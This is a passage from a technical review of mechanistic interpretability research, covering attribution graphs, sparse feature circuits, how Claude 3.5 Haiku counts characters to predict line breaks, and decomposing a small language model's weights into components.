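| Products and founders | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Paintings and painters | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

All four averages are well above chance, and early layers overlap 1.4 to 3.0 times as much as late ones. The figures seem to compare questions about different things, such as Dallas and Oakland, although Birardi and Paulo present them as overlap between different phrasings of a question. Their 1,592 pairs are exactly the number of ways to pair different states, characters, products and paintings within each domain. The figures still show reuse, but some of the early overlap is unsurprising because all questions about state capitals share words such as "capital" and "state". Individual features behaved consistently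 across rewordings, with 85 to 98 per cent agreement on the word that activated them most.

The Dallas and Oakland graphs share 119 features that have the same label in both, and these carry about half of the influence in each graph. Another 29 features appear in both graphs under different labels, including 15 that are labelled "say Austin" in the Dallas graph and "say Sacramento" in the Oakland graph. These 15 probably promote state capitals in general, so each label describes only what the feature does in one prompt. The two graphs are more alike than those for about 93 per cent of pairs of states.

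### Testing the groups by swapping answers

To test the automatic groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, leaving attention free to change. The model's answer changed to the intended capital for 72.8 per cent of the 2,450 ordered pairs of states. The rate was 4.2 per cent when they used features with the same total influence on the graph, chosen without regard to their labels. The table gives the success rate in each domain for the labelled groups and for random features matched in number and layer.

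| Domain | Labelled groups (%) | Random features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Characters and authors | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Products and founders | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| Paintings and painters | 18.9 | 1.1 |

The scoring favoured the labelled groups, because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, at either the standard strength or a tuned one. When the researchers used one combination at the standard strength for all the states, the best result was 43.6 per cent. They also made several attempts with the random features, though fewer, so the extra attempts are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

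Removing an answer was much easier than installing a new one. Random features removed the original capital in about 84 per cent of pairs, nearly as often as the labelled groups did, and they removed the original answer more often than those groups in the other three domains. If researchers had tested only whether suppressing "Texas" removes "Austin", they could have mistaken general damage for evidence that they had found the right features. General damage is much less likely to make the model answer "Sacramento", so that result is better evidence.

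A person had grouped the features in the Dallas graph by hand. When the researchers tried to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to Austin, the manual groups worked for 38 states and the automatic groups for 40. But the manual groups required amplifying only about four features per attempt, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups. The automatic groups seem to include many features that do little to change the answer.

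### A recurring core that may not match its name

The graphs described so far all explain a next-token prediction. A model can also represent a concept without mentioning it, as when it reads a quoted insult and continues with a neutral report. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces graphs back from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. These graphs explain the probe's score $\theta^{\top}x$ instead of a token's logit, where $\theta$ is the probe's learned direction and $x$ is an activation vector.

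Researchers trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features found only in the toxicity graphs lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Ablating the features found only in the next-token graphs changed the token every time and left the score almost unchanged. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the features found only in the probe's graphs changed the next token on a quarter of prompts.

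Palit and colleagues then compared the probe graphs for 100 prompts per concept. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, while the rest of the graph varied from prompt to prompt. They conclude that many different circuits share one core. But part of this result follows from how they chose the features. A feature that appears on only one or two prompts can't help much in predicting scores across 100 prompts, so the best predictors were always likely to be common.

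In two cases, researchers started with a human category and found a recurring feature that fits a different one. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of the 100 cases, but it was almost as active on negative prompts as on positive ones. Palit and colleagues think it detects the kind of text, here mostly film reviews, rather than the reviewer's opinion. One reasoning feature appeared on 71 prompts and never on the simple-recall prompts used for comparison. It responds to choices such as "formal or casual", so it detects a form of question that was common in the reasoning data.

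### Reading a thousand graphs with a language model

Annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours, so it is hard to look for patterns across many prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the job to GPT-5 mini. The model describes each feature from text that activates it, sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the remaining features and then tidies the groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with several hundred features.

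The team compared the automatic groups with human ones from 15 annotated graphs, which come with the public library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit-Tracer*. In one test, a language model read a summary of a supernode and had to pick its member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 81 per cent of the time for automatic groups of similar size to the human ones, and 67 per cent for the human groups. This test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini had formed them by reading the same kind of descriptions. When the test used passages of text instead, both kinds of group scored the same, about 82 per cent, where chance was 50 per cent.

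The method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing that supernode made the right answer less likely. But the researchers knew in advance which step to look for. Labels for arithmetic prompts were too coarse to show the structure that earlier studies had found.

For a more open search, Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, after filtering out those whose next token was very predictable or a stop word such as "the". GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each annotated graph was, using handwritten criteria, and the team used the ratings to choose 10 for people to read. They found two of the 10 interesting.

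In the first, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". River features were active, though the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to name the Flathead River. The researchers suggest that it was planning ahead. Suppressing the river features and checking whether "Fork" became less likely would help test this. In the second, the prompt ended with "won the Academy Award for Best", and the graph contained separate groups for animation, documentaries and other award categories, as if the model were preparing several answers at once.

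The search shows that automatic filtering can find examples worth studying. Nobody read the other 990 graphs, so the number of examples it missed is unknown, and two in 1,000 is not an estimate of how often a model does something interesting.

### How human categories return

The Wikipedia search didn't require anyone to name a task first, but the instructions to the annotator contain strong assumptions about what a useful unit looks like. The annotator is told to keep names to five words or fewer, use everyday vocabulary, drop groups with no clear link to the prompt's reasoning or its predicted output, and leave prepositions, punctuation and word fragments ungrouped. One line reads, "Sentence structure-level grammar is mostly pointless", with an exception for prompts about grammar.

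These rules make a graph easier to read, which is a reasonable aim for a tool meant to suggest hypotheses. They also remove many of the units that bottom-up searches have found. Clustering gradients found commas after time phrases, and most of the directions that Kangaslahti and colleagues kept in their Wikipedia model had clusters that matched part-of-speech patterns. This annotator would probably discard both. The model's units would then appear to be cities, rivers and awards, partly because the instructions excluded much of the rest.

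The interest ratings add a second filter. A graph that surprises a reader is more likely to reach human review than one showing a routine process that the model uses on every page, although the routine process may be more important to the model's computation. The annotator is also instructed to keep groups that name rival answers of the same type, which is the pattern in the Academy Award graph. It could keep only features that were present, but it had no similar instruction to keep other kinds of structure.

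Rules have the same problem. Birardi and Paulo took their four roles from earlier case studies. When they clustered about 8,000 features by the same measurements without using the roles, the best number of groups was 8, 10 or 13, depending on the method. The four roles were a coarse version of these groups, and the category for single-word detectors seemed to combine two different kinds of feature. Their rules also relied on a list of 87 English function words, and the grouping failed on a French prompt until they added French ones.

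### Repeated features and repeated connections

The same feature can appear in two graphs as part of different mechanisms. For example, a "Texas" feature might promote Austin in one graph and a style of cooking in the other. To find a mechanism that the model reuses, researchers would have to look for repeated subgraphs, in which the same features are connected in the same way.

None of these studies searches ordinary text in this way. Birardi and Paulo compare sets of features and their labels, and Palit and colleagues count how often individual features appear. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, come closer to combining graphs. They studied how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and used Patel and colleagues' annotation method to merge influential features from many responses into shared concepts. But merging by concept can join features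 with similar descriptions and different effects. Anthropic has published graphs that its researchers hadn't yet analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them.

A basic search would count connections. Suppose two features appear together in 200 of 10,000 graphs. If the first strongly activates the second in 190 of those 200, the connection is a good candidate for a reusable part. If it does so in only 10, the connection probably depends on context. The count could still miss reusable parts. Pruning may remove a connection from some graphs because other influences were larger there. Feature splitting could spread one connection over many narrow features, each of them rare. A mechanism that works by changing attention would not appear at all.

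Ameisen and colleagues also studied the transcoder's weights directly instead of collecting graphs. These weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle they contain all the repeated connections. But features interfere with one another, and the raw weights are often harder to interpret than a single graph. The team still used them to study the circuits for adding small numbers, a task with a limited set of inputs and known right answers.

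### Human choices and the six tests

Researchers choose the type of transcoder, the pruning thresholds and usually the prompts. They also define the supernodes, either directly or through instructions to a language model. The units do best on intervention, because swapping labelled groups produced specific new answers in both Haiku and Gemma. They also pass part of the prediction test, since supernode descriptions helped a language model recognise new passages that would activate the features. Swaps are less reliable at producing a particular answer. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change an answer from Vermont's capital to Topeka, the model named Hutchinson, another city in Kansas.

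There is good evidence that the same features recur on related prompts, but no one has tested whether whole subgraphs recur on unrelated text. Researchers have found the two-step route to a state capital in two models and with different kinds of transcoder, though the later teams were looking for it. None of the comparisons used transcoders trained from different random seeds, so the features may vary between training runs, as dictionary entries do.

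A pruned graph briefly describes one prediction, but each new prompt needs a new graph. The transcoder behind the Gemma graphs has about 2.5 million features, each with a separate output vector for every layer it writes to, so it is many times larger than the model. The method produces a graph for any prompt, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of these graphs don't give a satisfying explanation. Even the successful ones don't explain why the attention heads attend where they do.

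## Looking inside three discovered clusters

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for a circuit behind each cluster to find out how the model makes the predictions in it. If a single mechanism produces all of those predictions, the circuit should contain one route to the output.

### From raw text to circuits

Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, the small model whose gradients Michaud and colleagues had clustered. They too kept only tokens that the model predicted confidently and could not predict by copying. They then clustered the tokens by activations, by the strengths of sparse autoencoder features, by each activation's estimated effect on the prediction, and by gradients. For gradients they used 100,000 tokens, ten times as many as Michaud and colleagues, and compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection.

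The circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features. The team trained a dictionary for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. As in an attribution graph, error nodes stand for what the dictionaries fail to reconstruct.

A feature belongs in the circuit if it has a large indirect effect, which is the change in the output when researchers change the feature and let later parts of the model respond. For a feature with strength $a$ on text $x$, the effect is

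$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid a=0) - m(x),$$

where $m$ is the loss on the correct next token. A positive value means that the feature helps the prediction. Measuring this directly would require a separate run of the model for every feature. A quicker method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects together by multiplying each feature's gradient by the change in its strength:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(0-a).$$

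Attribution patching can greatly underestimate a feature's effect when that effect levels off as the feature gets stronger. Suppose the loss is $e^{-a}$ and the feature has a strength of 2. Removing the feature raises the loss from 0.14 to 1, an effect of 0.86. But the gradient at that strength is only −0.14, so attribution patching gives 0.27. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient at ten strengths between zero and the actual value, a method called integrated gradients, which gives 0.95 here. In Pythia, attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the early layers, where integrated gradients was much more accurate.

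The team summed each feature's effects over all token positions, averaged the sums over the cluster, and kept the features whose average was above a threshold. They selected connections in a similar way.

Predictions in a cluster have no contrasting prompts to take activations from, so Marks and colleagues set features to zero instead. Zero is a natural value for a dictionary feature because most features are inactive on most tokens. But this method finds everything that helps predict the token, including features that help with many other predictions.

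### Checks on tasks with known answers

The team first tested their circuits on subject–verb agreement. Fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison slightly favours the feature circuit, because each of its error nodes contains a whole vector.

One agreement circuit handled a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", and another handled a prepositional phrase in the same position, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The two circuits shared over 85 per cent of their features, although grammar books describe these constructions separately.

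The best evidence that people can interpret these circuits comes from a classifier that the team trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers read the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and ablated them. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 62 to 88 per cent, and the share of answers that matched gender fell from 87 to 54 per cent.

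### Cluster 382: the next number in a sequence

The predictions in cluster 382 continue a numbered sequence. For example, the model predicts "4" after "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". Early features in the circuit detect particular tokens such as "3", and later ones also respond to the same number written as "iii" or "Three".

The circuit then uses two kinds of attention feature. Succession features promote the next item after many different numbers and letters. Narrow induction features each recognise one pattern, such as "A3 … A", where A stands for a repeated word like "Chapter". In this example, the induction feature supplies the 3 and a succession feature turns it into 4, so the circuit promotes the next number rather than copying the previous one. The strongest feature in the last layer performs this step from 3 to 4.

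Marks and colleagues excluded predictions that the model could make by copying, but induction features still appeared because the model also uses them to count. Without the circuits, sorting behaviours into separate groups would not reveal this reuse.

The paper describes the cluster as a union of distinct mechanisms, but the number of mechanisms here depends on the level of detail. The detectors for different numbers are separate parts that work with general succession features, so we could also call the whole arrangement one counting mechanism with many detectors.

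### Cluster 475: the word "to"

Cluster 475 contains predictions of "to" before a verb, and it is stronger evidence for two mechanisms. The circuit starts with features for words that often lead to an infinitive, such as "remember" and "require", then splits into two routes. One detects verbs, participles and adjectives that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". The other detects an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". Both routes promote "to" in the last layer without fully merging.

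Each sentence seems to need only one of these routes. A grammarian would also distinguish the two constructions, so in this case the human categories match the mechanisms better than the discovered cluster does. The clustering probably grouped the constructions together because both lead to the same token and share some early features.

A circuit averaged over a cluster can't show which features worked together on a particular prediction. The researchers inferred the two routes from the connections and from the text that activates each feature. They don't report a direct test, such as ablating the object features and checking whether predictions like "They asked us to" get worse while those like "They were excited to" do not. They also kept only the strongest nodes to keep the diagrams readable, and weaker features might connect the two routes. The 86-node agreement circuit they labelled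 by hand had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Marks and colleagues call evaluating the clusters and their circuits "an important open problem". With subject–verb agreement, researchers know which verb is correct and can measure how well a circuit chooses it. Nobody has a comparable reference for which predictions belong in the same cluster. The pipeline produced thousands of circuits, but the team published full annotations for only these two.

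### Line breaks in text of limited width

One cluster that Michaud and colleagues found contained line breaks in text with a limited line width, such as old emails and source code. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts such breaks. Predicting them is hard because the limit applies to characters, but the model receives tokens without information about how many characters each contains.

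The opening of the Gettysburg Address shows the problem. With a limit of 40 characters, it breaks as follows:

| Line | Characters | Next word | Length if it stayed on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four score and seven years ago our | 34 | fathers | 42 |
| fathers brought forth on this continent, | 40 | a | 42 |
| a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and | 39 | dedicated | 49 |
| dedicated to the proposition that all | 37 | men | 41 |

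After "all", three characters remain, but "men" needs four with its space, so the line breaks. The model also has to infer the limit, which the first three lines narrow to 40 or 41 characters. If it were 41, "men" would fit, so even perfect counting wouldn't be enough to predict the break with certainty.

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku gave line breaks a high probability in the right places at every width.

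### A character count on a curve

To see how Haiku represents the count, the team averaged its activations in an early layer over all tokens at the same position in a line. The averages for counts of 1 to 150 lie along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, somewhat like a spring.

A curve is a good compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. A straight line would require either a huge range of vector lengths or neighbouring counts so close together that noise could make them hard to tell apart. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A linear formula still predicted the count very well from the activations, so researchers who relied on that result alone could have mistaken the curve for a straight line.

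The team also found ten dictionary features that divide the curve into overlapping ranges. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely. The ranges get wider as the count increases.

Attention heads in the first two layers do the counting together. Several heads in the first layer estimate how many tokens have appeared since the last line break, multiply by an average length of about four characters, and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output varies along a nearly straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Heads in the second layer then refine the estimate.

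### Comparing the count with the line width

At each line break, Haiku represents the length of the line that has just ended on a similar curve. Attention heads that the team call boundary heads compare this width with the current count. An attention head transforms the vectors at two positions and attends more strongly when the results point in similar directions. If $c_i$ is the vector for a count of $i$ and $w_k$ the vector for a width of $k$, then

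$$(W_Q c_i)\cdot(W_K w_k) \quad\text{is largest when}\quad k = i+\varepsilon,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's weights and $\varepsilon$ is a small offset. The head therefore attends most to the previous line break when the current line is almost as long as the previous one.

In a simplified version, both curves are dials and each character takes up 2 degrees. A count of 37 is at 74 degrees and a width of 40 is at 80 degrees. A head that turns the count dial forward by 6 degrees lines it up with the width dial when three characters remain, whatever the width.

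One boundary head isn't enough to estimate the remaining space, because its output is much the same whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, and together they give a clear estimate.

Near its end, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the likely next word along almost perpendicular directions. Their combinations form a grid, and a flat boundary can separate those where the word fits from those where it doesn't. When Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real data, it ranked a token that should be a line break above one that shouldn't 91 per cent of the time. They don't know how Haiku handles words made of several tokens.

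### Interventions and an illusion

The team first ablated the dimensions that represent the character count. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. They also ablated random dimensions for comparison.

They then changed Haiku's representation of the character count in one prompt. The current line had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and "aluminum" would have brought the line to 51. They subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Changing only the six main dimensions, in three early layers, was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. Similar changes to the estimate of remaining space also altered the prediction.

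Some counting heads also attend to @@, which marks sections in files that record changes to code. The researchers predicted that @@ would divert these heads' attention in ordinary text. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break. The researchers also tried 180 two-character strings. A line break remained the top prediction with most of them, and most of the strings that caused large disruptions were related to code or used as separators. Strings that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to change the prediction more.

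The line-break mechanism predicted a new kind of mistake, while the accounts of indirect objects and arithmetic did not explain well which ordinary examples their models get wrong. The illusion also shows that the counting heads have other uses, so removing them would probably affect more than line breaks.

### How discovery and a chosen task worked together

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with patching and simple classifiers, but made little progress. They hadn't yet realised that Haiku represents the current count separately from the line width, and they were looking for combinations of quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

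The team used an attribution graph to find the relevant features. In examples of text where these were active, dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about line breaks. Their roles became clear only when the team measured them on text wrapped at known widths. The team therefore used unsupervised features to work out what to look for, then a designed task to learn what those features did.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on publicly available models, also found that automatic descriptions of features often miss their role in counting. Methods that rely on such descriptions to sort thousands of features may therefore sort some of them incorrectly.

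### Behaviours that recur and mechanisms that may not

The three clusters differ in how their behaviour relates to mechanisms. The "to" cluster seems to combine two routes. Continuing a number sequence involves specific detectors and a general succession step. Line breaking in Haiku combines several parts, including the count, the width and a guess at the next word. Some of those parts have other uses, since Haiku needs to predict the next word whether or not the line is about to end. A cluster can therefore be a good starting point without being one of the indivisible units that the quanta hypothesis describes.

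Line breaking appeared in clusters from Pythia models with 14 million and 70 million parameters, and Haiku, a much larger model, also does it well. This fits the idea that larger models keep the skills of smaller ones. But the follow-up found that model size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks, so training data or architecture must matter too.

Evidence that the mechanism recurs is much weaker. The follow-up found features in open models that peak at particular positions, much like Haiku's counting features. Gurnee and colleagues also published attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, but didn't analyse them in detail. Nobody in these studies tested whether Pythia compares a character count with a line width the way Haiku does. A small model could use a rougher method, such as breaking after a typical number of tokens. Wrapping the same text at different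 widths and looking for boundary heads in Pythia would help settle the question.

### Human choices and the six tests

Marks and colleagues chose which tokens to include, how to cluster them, and how strong a feature had to be to enter a circuit. People then interpreted the features. Gurnee and colleagues chose to measure length in characters. They focused on attention heads in the first two layers because those heads affected the count about four times as much as the MLPs did.

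All three behaviours recur across documents. The line-break mechanism has the strongest evidence from interventions and predictions, while the evidence for the two Pythia circuits is mainly estimated effects and people's interpretations of features. Similar ranges of Haiku's character counts reappeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some features split by line width. Different clustering methods also found line breaks and number sequences.

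The curve gives a shorter account of counting than a list of interactions between features, though Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure how much it would shorten a description of Haiku. They call the added complexity of a description that leaves out such structure a "complexity tax". It is also unclear how much of a model's behavior these findings cover. The Pythia pipeline made circuits for thousands of clusters, but only for tokens that the model predicted confidently, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure how much ordinary text involves the line-break mechanism.

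## Splitting the weights of a small language model into components

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the study of line breaks all start from activations, which show what a model represents on a given input, rather than from the weights, which turn one set of activations into the next. An attribution graph may show "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, but it doesn't identify which weights are responsible. A transcoder doesn't identify them either, because it replaces an MLP with a different kind of function that may compute the same output in another way.

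Clustering gradients grouped predictions by the weights they depended on, but it didn't isolate any part of the model. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting up the weights directly, partly because dictionaries of different sizes give different units. They treat all the weights as one long vector and look for simpler vectors that add up to it. Each of these is a candidate mechanism and can include weights from many neurons, heads and layers. If a model stored the fact that the sky is blue along one such vector, subtracting that vector from the weights should harm the model's predictions on text that needs this fact and leave its other predictions unchanged.

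### Short descriptions of what a model uses

Braun and colleagues set three requirements for these components:

1. They add up to the original weights.
2. The model needs only a few of them to produce its output on any one input.
3. Each is simple, which means that it involves few layers and has low rank.

A rank-one matrix reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output, and a matrix of higher rank is a sum of several rank-one matrices. The researchers call the first requirement faithfulness. It differs from the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns behaviour, because two networks can behave alike with different weights.

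The requirements come from the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the shortest description of some data is the best one. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is accurate but unnecessarily long. Braun and colleagues try to shorten the description of what the network uses on each input $x$, which they measure roughly as

$$\sum_c s_c(x) \sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l}).$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is active on that input and 0 otherwise, and $P_{c,l}$ is the component's matrix in layer $l$. A single component containing the whole network would keep the number of components low, but its rank would be very high. The compression test requires a shorter description of the whole model, and a low value of this measure doesn't guarantee one because it counts only the active components.

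### A matrix with two parts

Suppose a layer has this weight matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices on the right have rank one. On the input (1, 1), the first gives (4, 2) and the second gives (0, 0). On the input (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (2, 6). Only one of the two matrices therefore contributes to the output for each input, although all four of the original weights contribute for both. Studying the weights one at a time would not reveal this division.

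We could also split the matrix into its two columns, which are rank-one parts that add up to the same matrix. But both inputs would then need both parts, so the first split gives a shorter description. Which split is better depends on the data. If every input were a mixture such as (3, 1), each input would need both parts under either split, and neither split would give a shorter description.

### From estimated importance to random ablation

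Braun and colleagues' original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the most important components and trains them to reproduce the network's output. The method recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks. One of these computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread its functions over several layers. But each component is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components would need as much memory as a thousand copies of the network.

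*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a cheaper version that splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can later combine across layers. It also replaces the gradient estimates with a second network, trained to predict how important each subcomponent is on a given input. If the predicted importance is $g$, the method multiplies the subcomponent by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

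where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training penalises importance and any change in the model's output, so a low importance score is a claim that partly or wholly removing the subcomponent would make no difference.

The partial removals guard against misleading decompositions. In the example above, we could add a third part that writes (5, 0) on the input (1, 1) and a fourth that writes (−5, 0). The parts would still add up to the original matrix, and removing both wouldn't change the output. Removing only the fourth would change the output from (4, 2) to (9, 2), which shows that the two added parts aren't irrelevant.

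### Searching for the worst ablation

With thousands of subcomponents, random ablations will rarely include the most damaging combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of $r$ to change the model's output as much as possible. It can weaken only subcomponents that the second network has scored as less than fully important. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and importance scores to better withstand both adversarial and random ablations.

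They also penalized subcomponents that are often important to the model. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes share a rank-one matrix, so the penalty is larger for one subcomponent that is important half the time than the total for two that are each important a quarter of the time.

The team, half of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each position in a text.

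Allowing up to four times as many subcomponents hardly changed the number in use, whereas larger transcoders used more features. This is good evidence that the method avoids feature splitting. The team also report that only 2.7 per cent of subcomponents in a small decomposition had several close matches in a large one, compared with 57 per cent of transcoder features. This is weaker evidence, because subcomponents from different runs seldom resemble one another closely.

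### A unit that spans several heads

An attention head matches a query vector from the current position with a key vector from a position it may attend to. One head in the model's second layer gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, and other heads in the layer perform part of the same function. Researchers studying whole heads, as in the work that found the indirect-object circuit, would probably label this one a previous-token head.

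Bushnaq and colleagues traced attention to recent tokens to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each of which extends over several heads. The query subcomponent is important on 97 per cent of tokens and the key subcomponent on nearly 100 per cent, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. When the team ablated query subcomponents one at a time, only ablating this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution removed that attention from every head that had shown it.

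The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for brackets, punctuation and line breaks, and this pair directs attention further back. Attention to the previous token is therefore produced by a pair of subcomponents, one of which also contributes to another behaviour.

### How the model predicts "her"

For "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction and found 150. Of the two strongest routes to the output, one starts at "princess" and carries information about gender to "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other starts at "lost" and promotes pronouns that can follow the verb. Ablating the attention subcomponent at the end of the first route made "his" the most likely word.

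When the team searched without the adversary, they found only six subcomponents, which formed almost exactly these two routes. The table gives the probability of "her" with each set.

| Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Others at random strengths | Others set by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the routes that promote other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same weakness because nobody tested them against an adversary. A plausible example is the three-connection circuit for indirect objects, which produced the right name but probably not in the way GPT-2 does.

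The larger set isn't a full explanation either. With it, the model gives "her" a probability close to 1, which the intact model does not, because the search optimized for a high probability of that word rather than a match with the intact model's probabilities. The team also describes only a few of the 150 subcomponents in detail. Ninety-five of the 150 reappear at the same positions in the corresponding set for "The prince lost his crown".

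Interventions on the full model gave clearer evidence in the case of bracket closing. After "< u , v", the model assigned ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating two MLP subcomponents lowered this to 0.046, and the model favoured other closing symbols such as ")". The ablation apparently removed information about which kind of bracket was open, but not the information that a bracket was open.

### What the unimportant parts still do

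If the importance scores were right, the model would work just as well without the subcomponents marked as unimportant. The table shows how much worse it works without them, measured by the average loss on new text and by the share of the original training that would produce the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82 |
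| Important ones, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27 |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 12 |

Using only the important subcomponents discards most of what the model gained after the first eighth of its training. The increases in loss look small because a model improves very slowly late in training.

The adversary does far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability. It was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 optimisation steps, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320, when the predictions had almost nothing in common with the original model's.

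Complete resistance to the adversary may be too strict a requirement. Suppose a model has 1,000 idle mechanisms, half of which add 0.01 to some activation and half of which subtract 0.01. Their effects cancel, so we would normally say that the model isn't using them. But an adversary that removes only the negative ones raises the activation by 5. To limit this, the team's evaluation makes the adversary use the same values of $r$ for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit the noise in each one. The restriction is sensible, but the team doesn't know how much resistance a decomposition needs before explanations of single predictions can be combined into an explanation of the model.

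### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers with them at once. For a given number of active units, their own subcomponents increased the loss less than the transcoders did. However, this test of the model's output favours the subcomponents, because the researchers trained them to preserve that output and trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations.

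The best transcoders that were also trained on the final output did better than the subcomponents under the conditions they had trained for. In one comparison, every transcoder received the original model's activations, and the loss rose by 0.23 with transcoders and 0.42 with subcomponents. But when transcoders trained this way received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 3. The increase with subcomponents stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. The transcoders had evidently learned solutions that worked only under particular conditions, so a low loss alone was weak evidence that they computed what the MLPs do.

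### Whether these are the model's own mechanisms

According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, the method is a step towards explaining computation "in the model's own terms". This is partly justified, because every combination of subcomponents is a possible setting of the original model's weights, while a transcoder can compute functions that the original architecture can't. The search also didn't require anyone to name a task beforehand.

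But a set of weights can be split in endless ways, and the training objective determines which split is chosen. This choice rests on the assumptions that a model uses different parts on different inputs and that low-rank parts are simple. Rank measures how simple a matrix is, which can differ from how simple the computation is once the nonlinear functions in the MLPs are included. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a principled way to measure the simplicity of the computation.

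They also repeated the decomposition with five random seeds. For each unit they found the most similar unit in another run and averaged the similarities, where 1 means identical.

| Units compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Directions that subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| Directions that subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| Features of per-layer transcoders trained on final output | 0.44 |
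| Features of per-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.81 |

The first figure makes the runs look less similar than they are, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. A similarity of 0.7 for each would give only 0.49. Even so, the agreement is well below that of ordinary transcoders. The untrained starting points scored only 0.13 for single directions, so the runs share some structure.

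Bushnaq and colleagues respond that a network may have many equally good decompositions and no single correct one. That may be true and would fit Dupré's view of categories. It also means finding a subcomponent in one run is weak evidence that the model has a corresponding part. Interventions on the model are better evidence. It would also help to know whether every run finds the same query and key pair for previous tokens.

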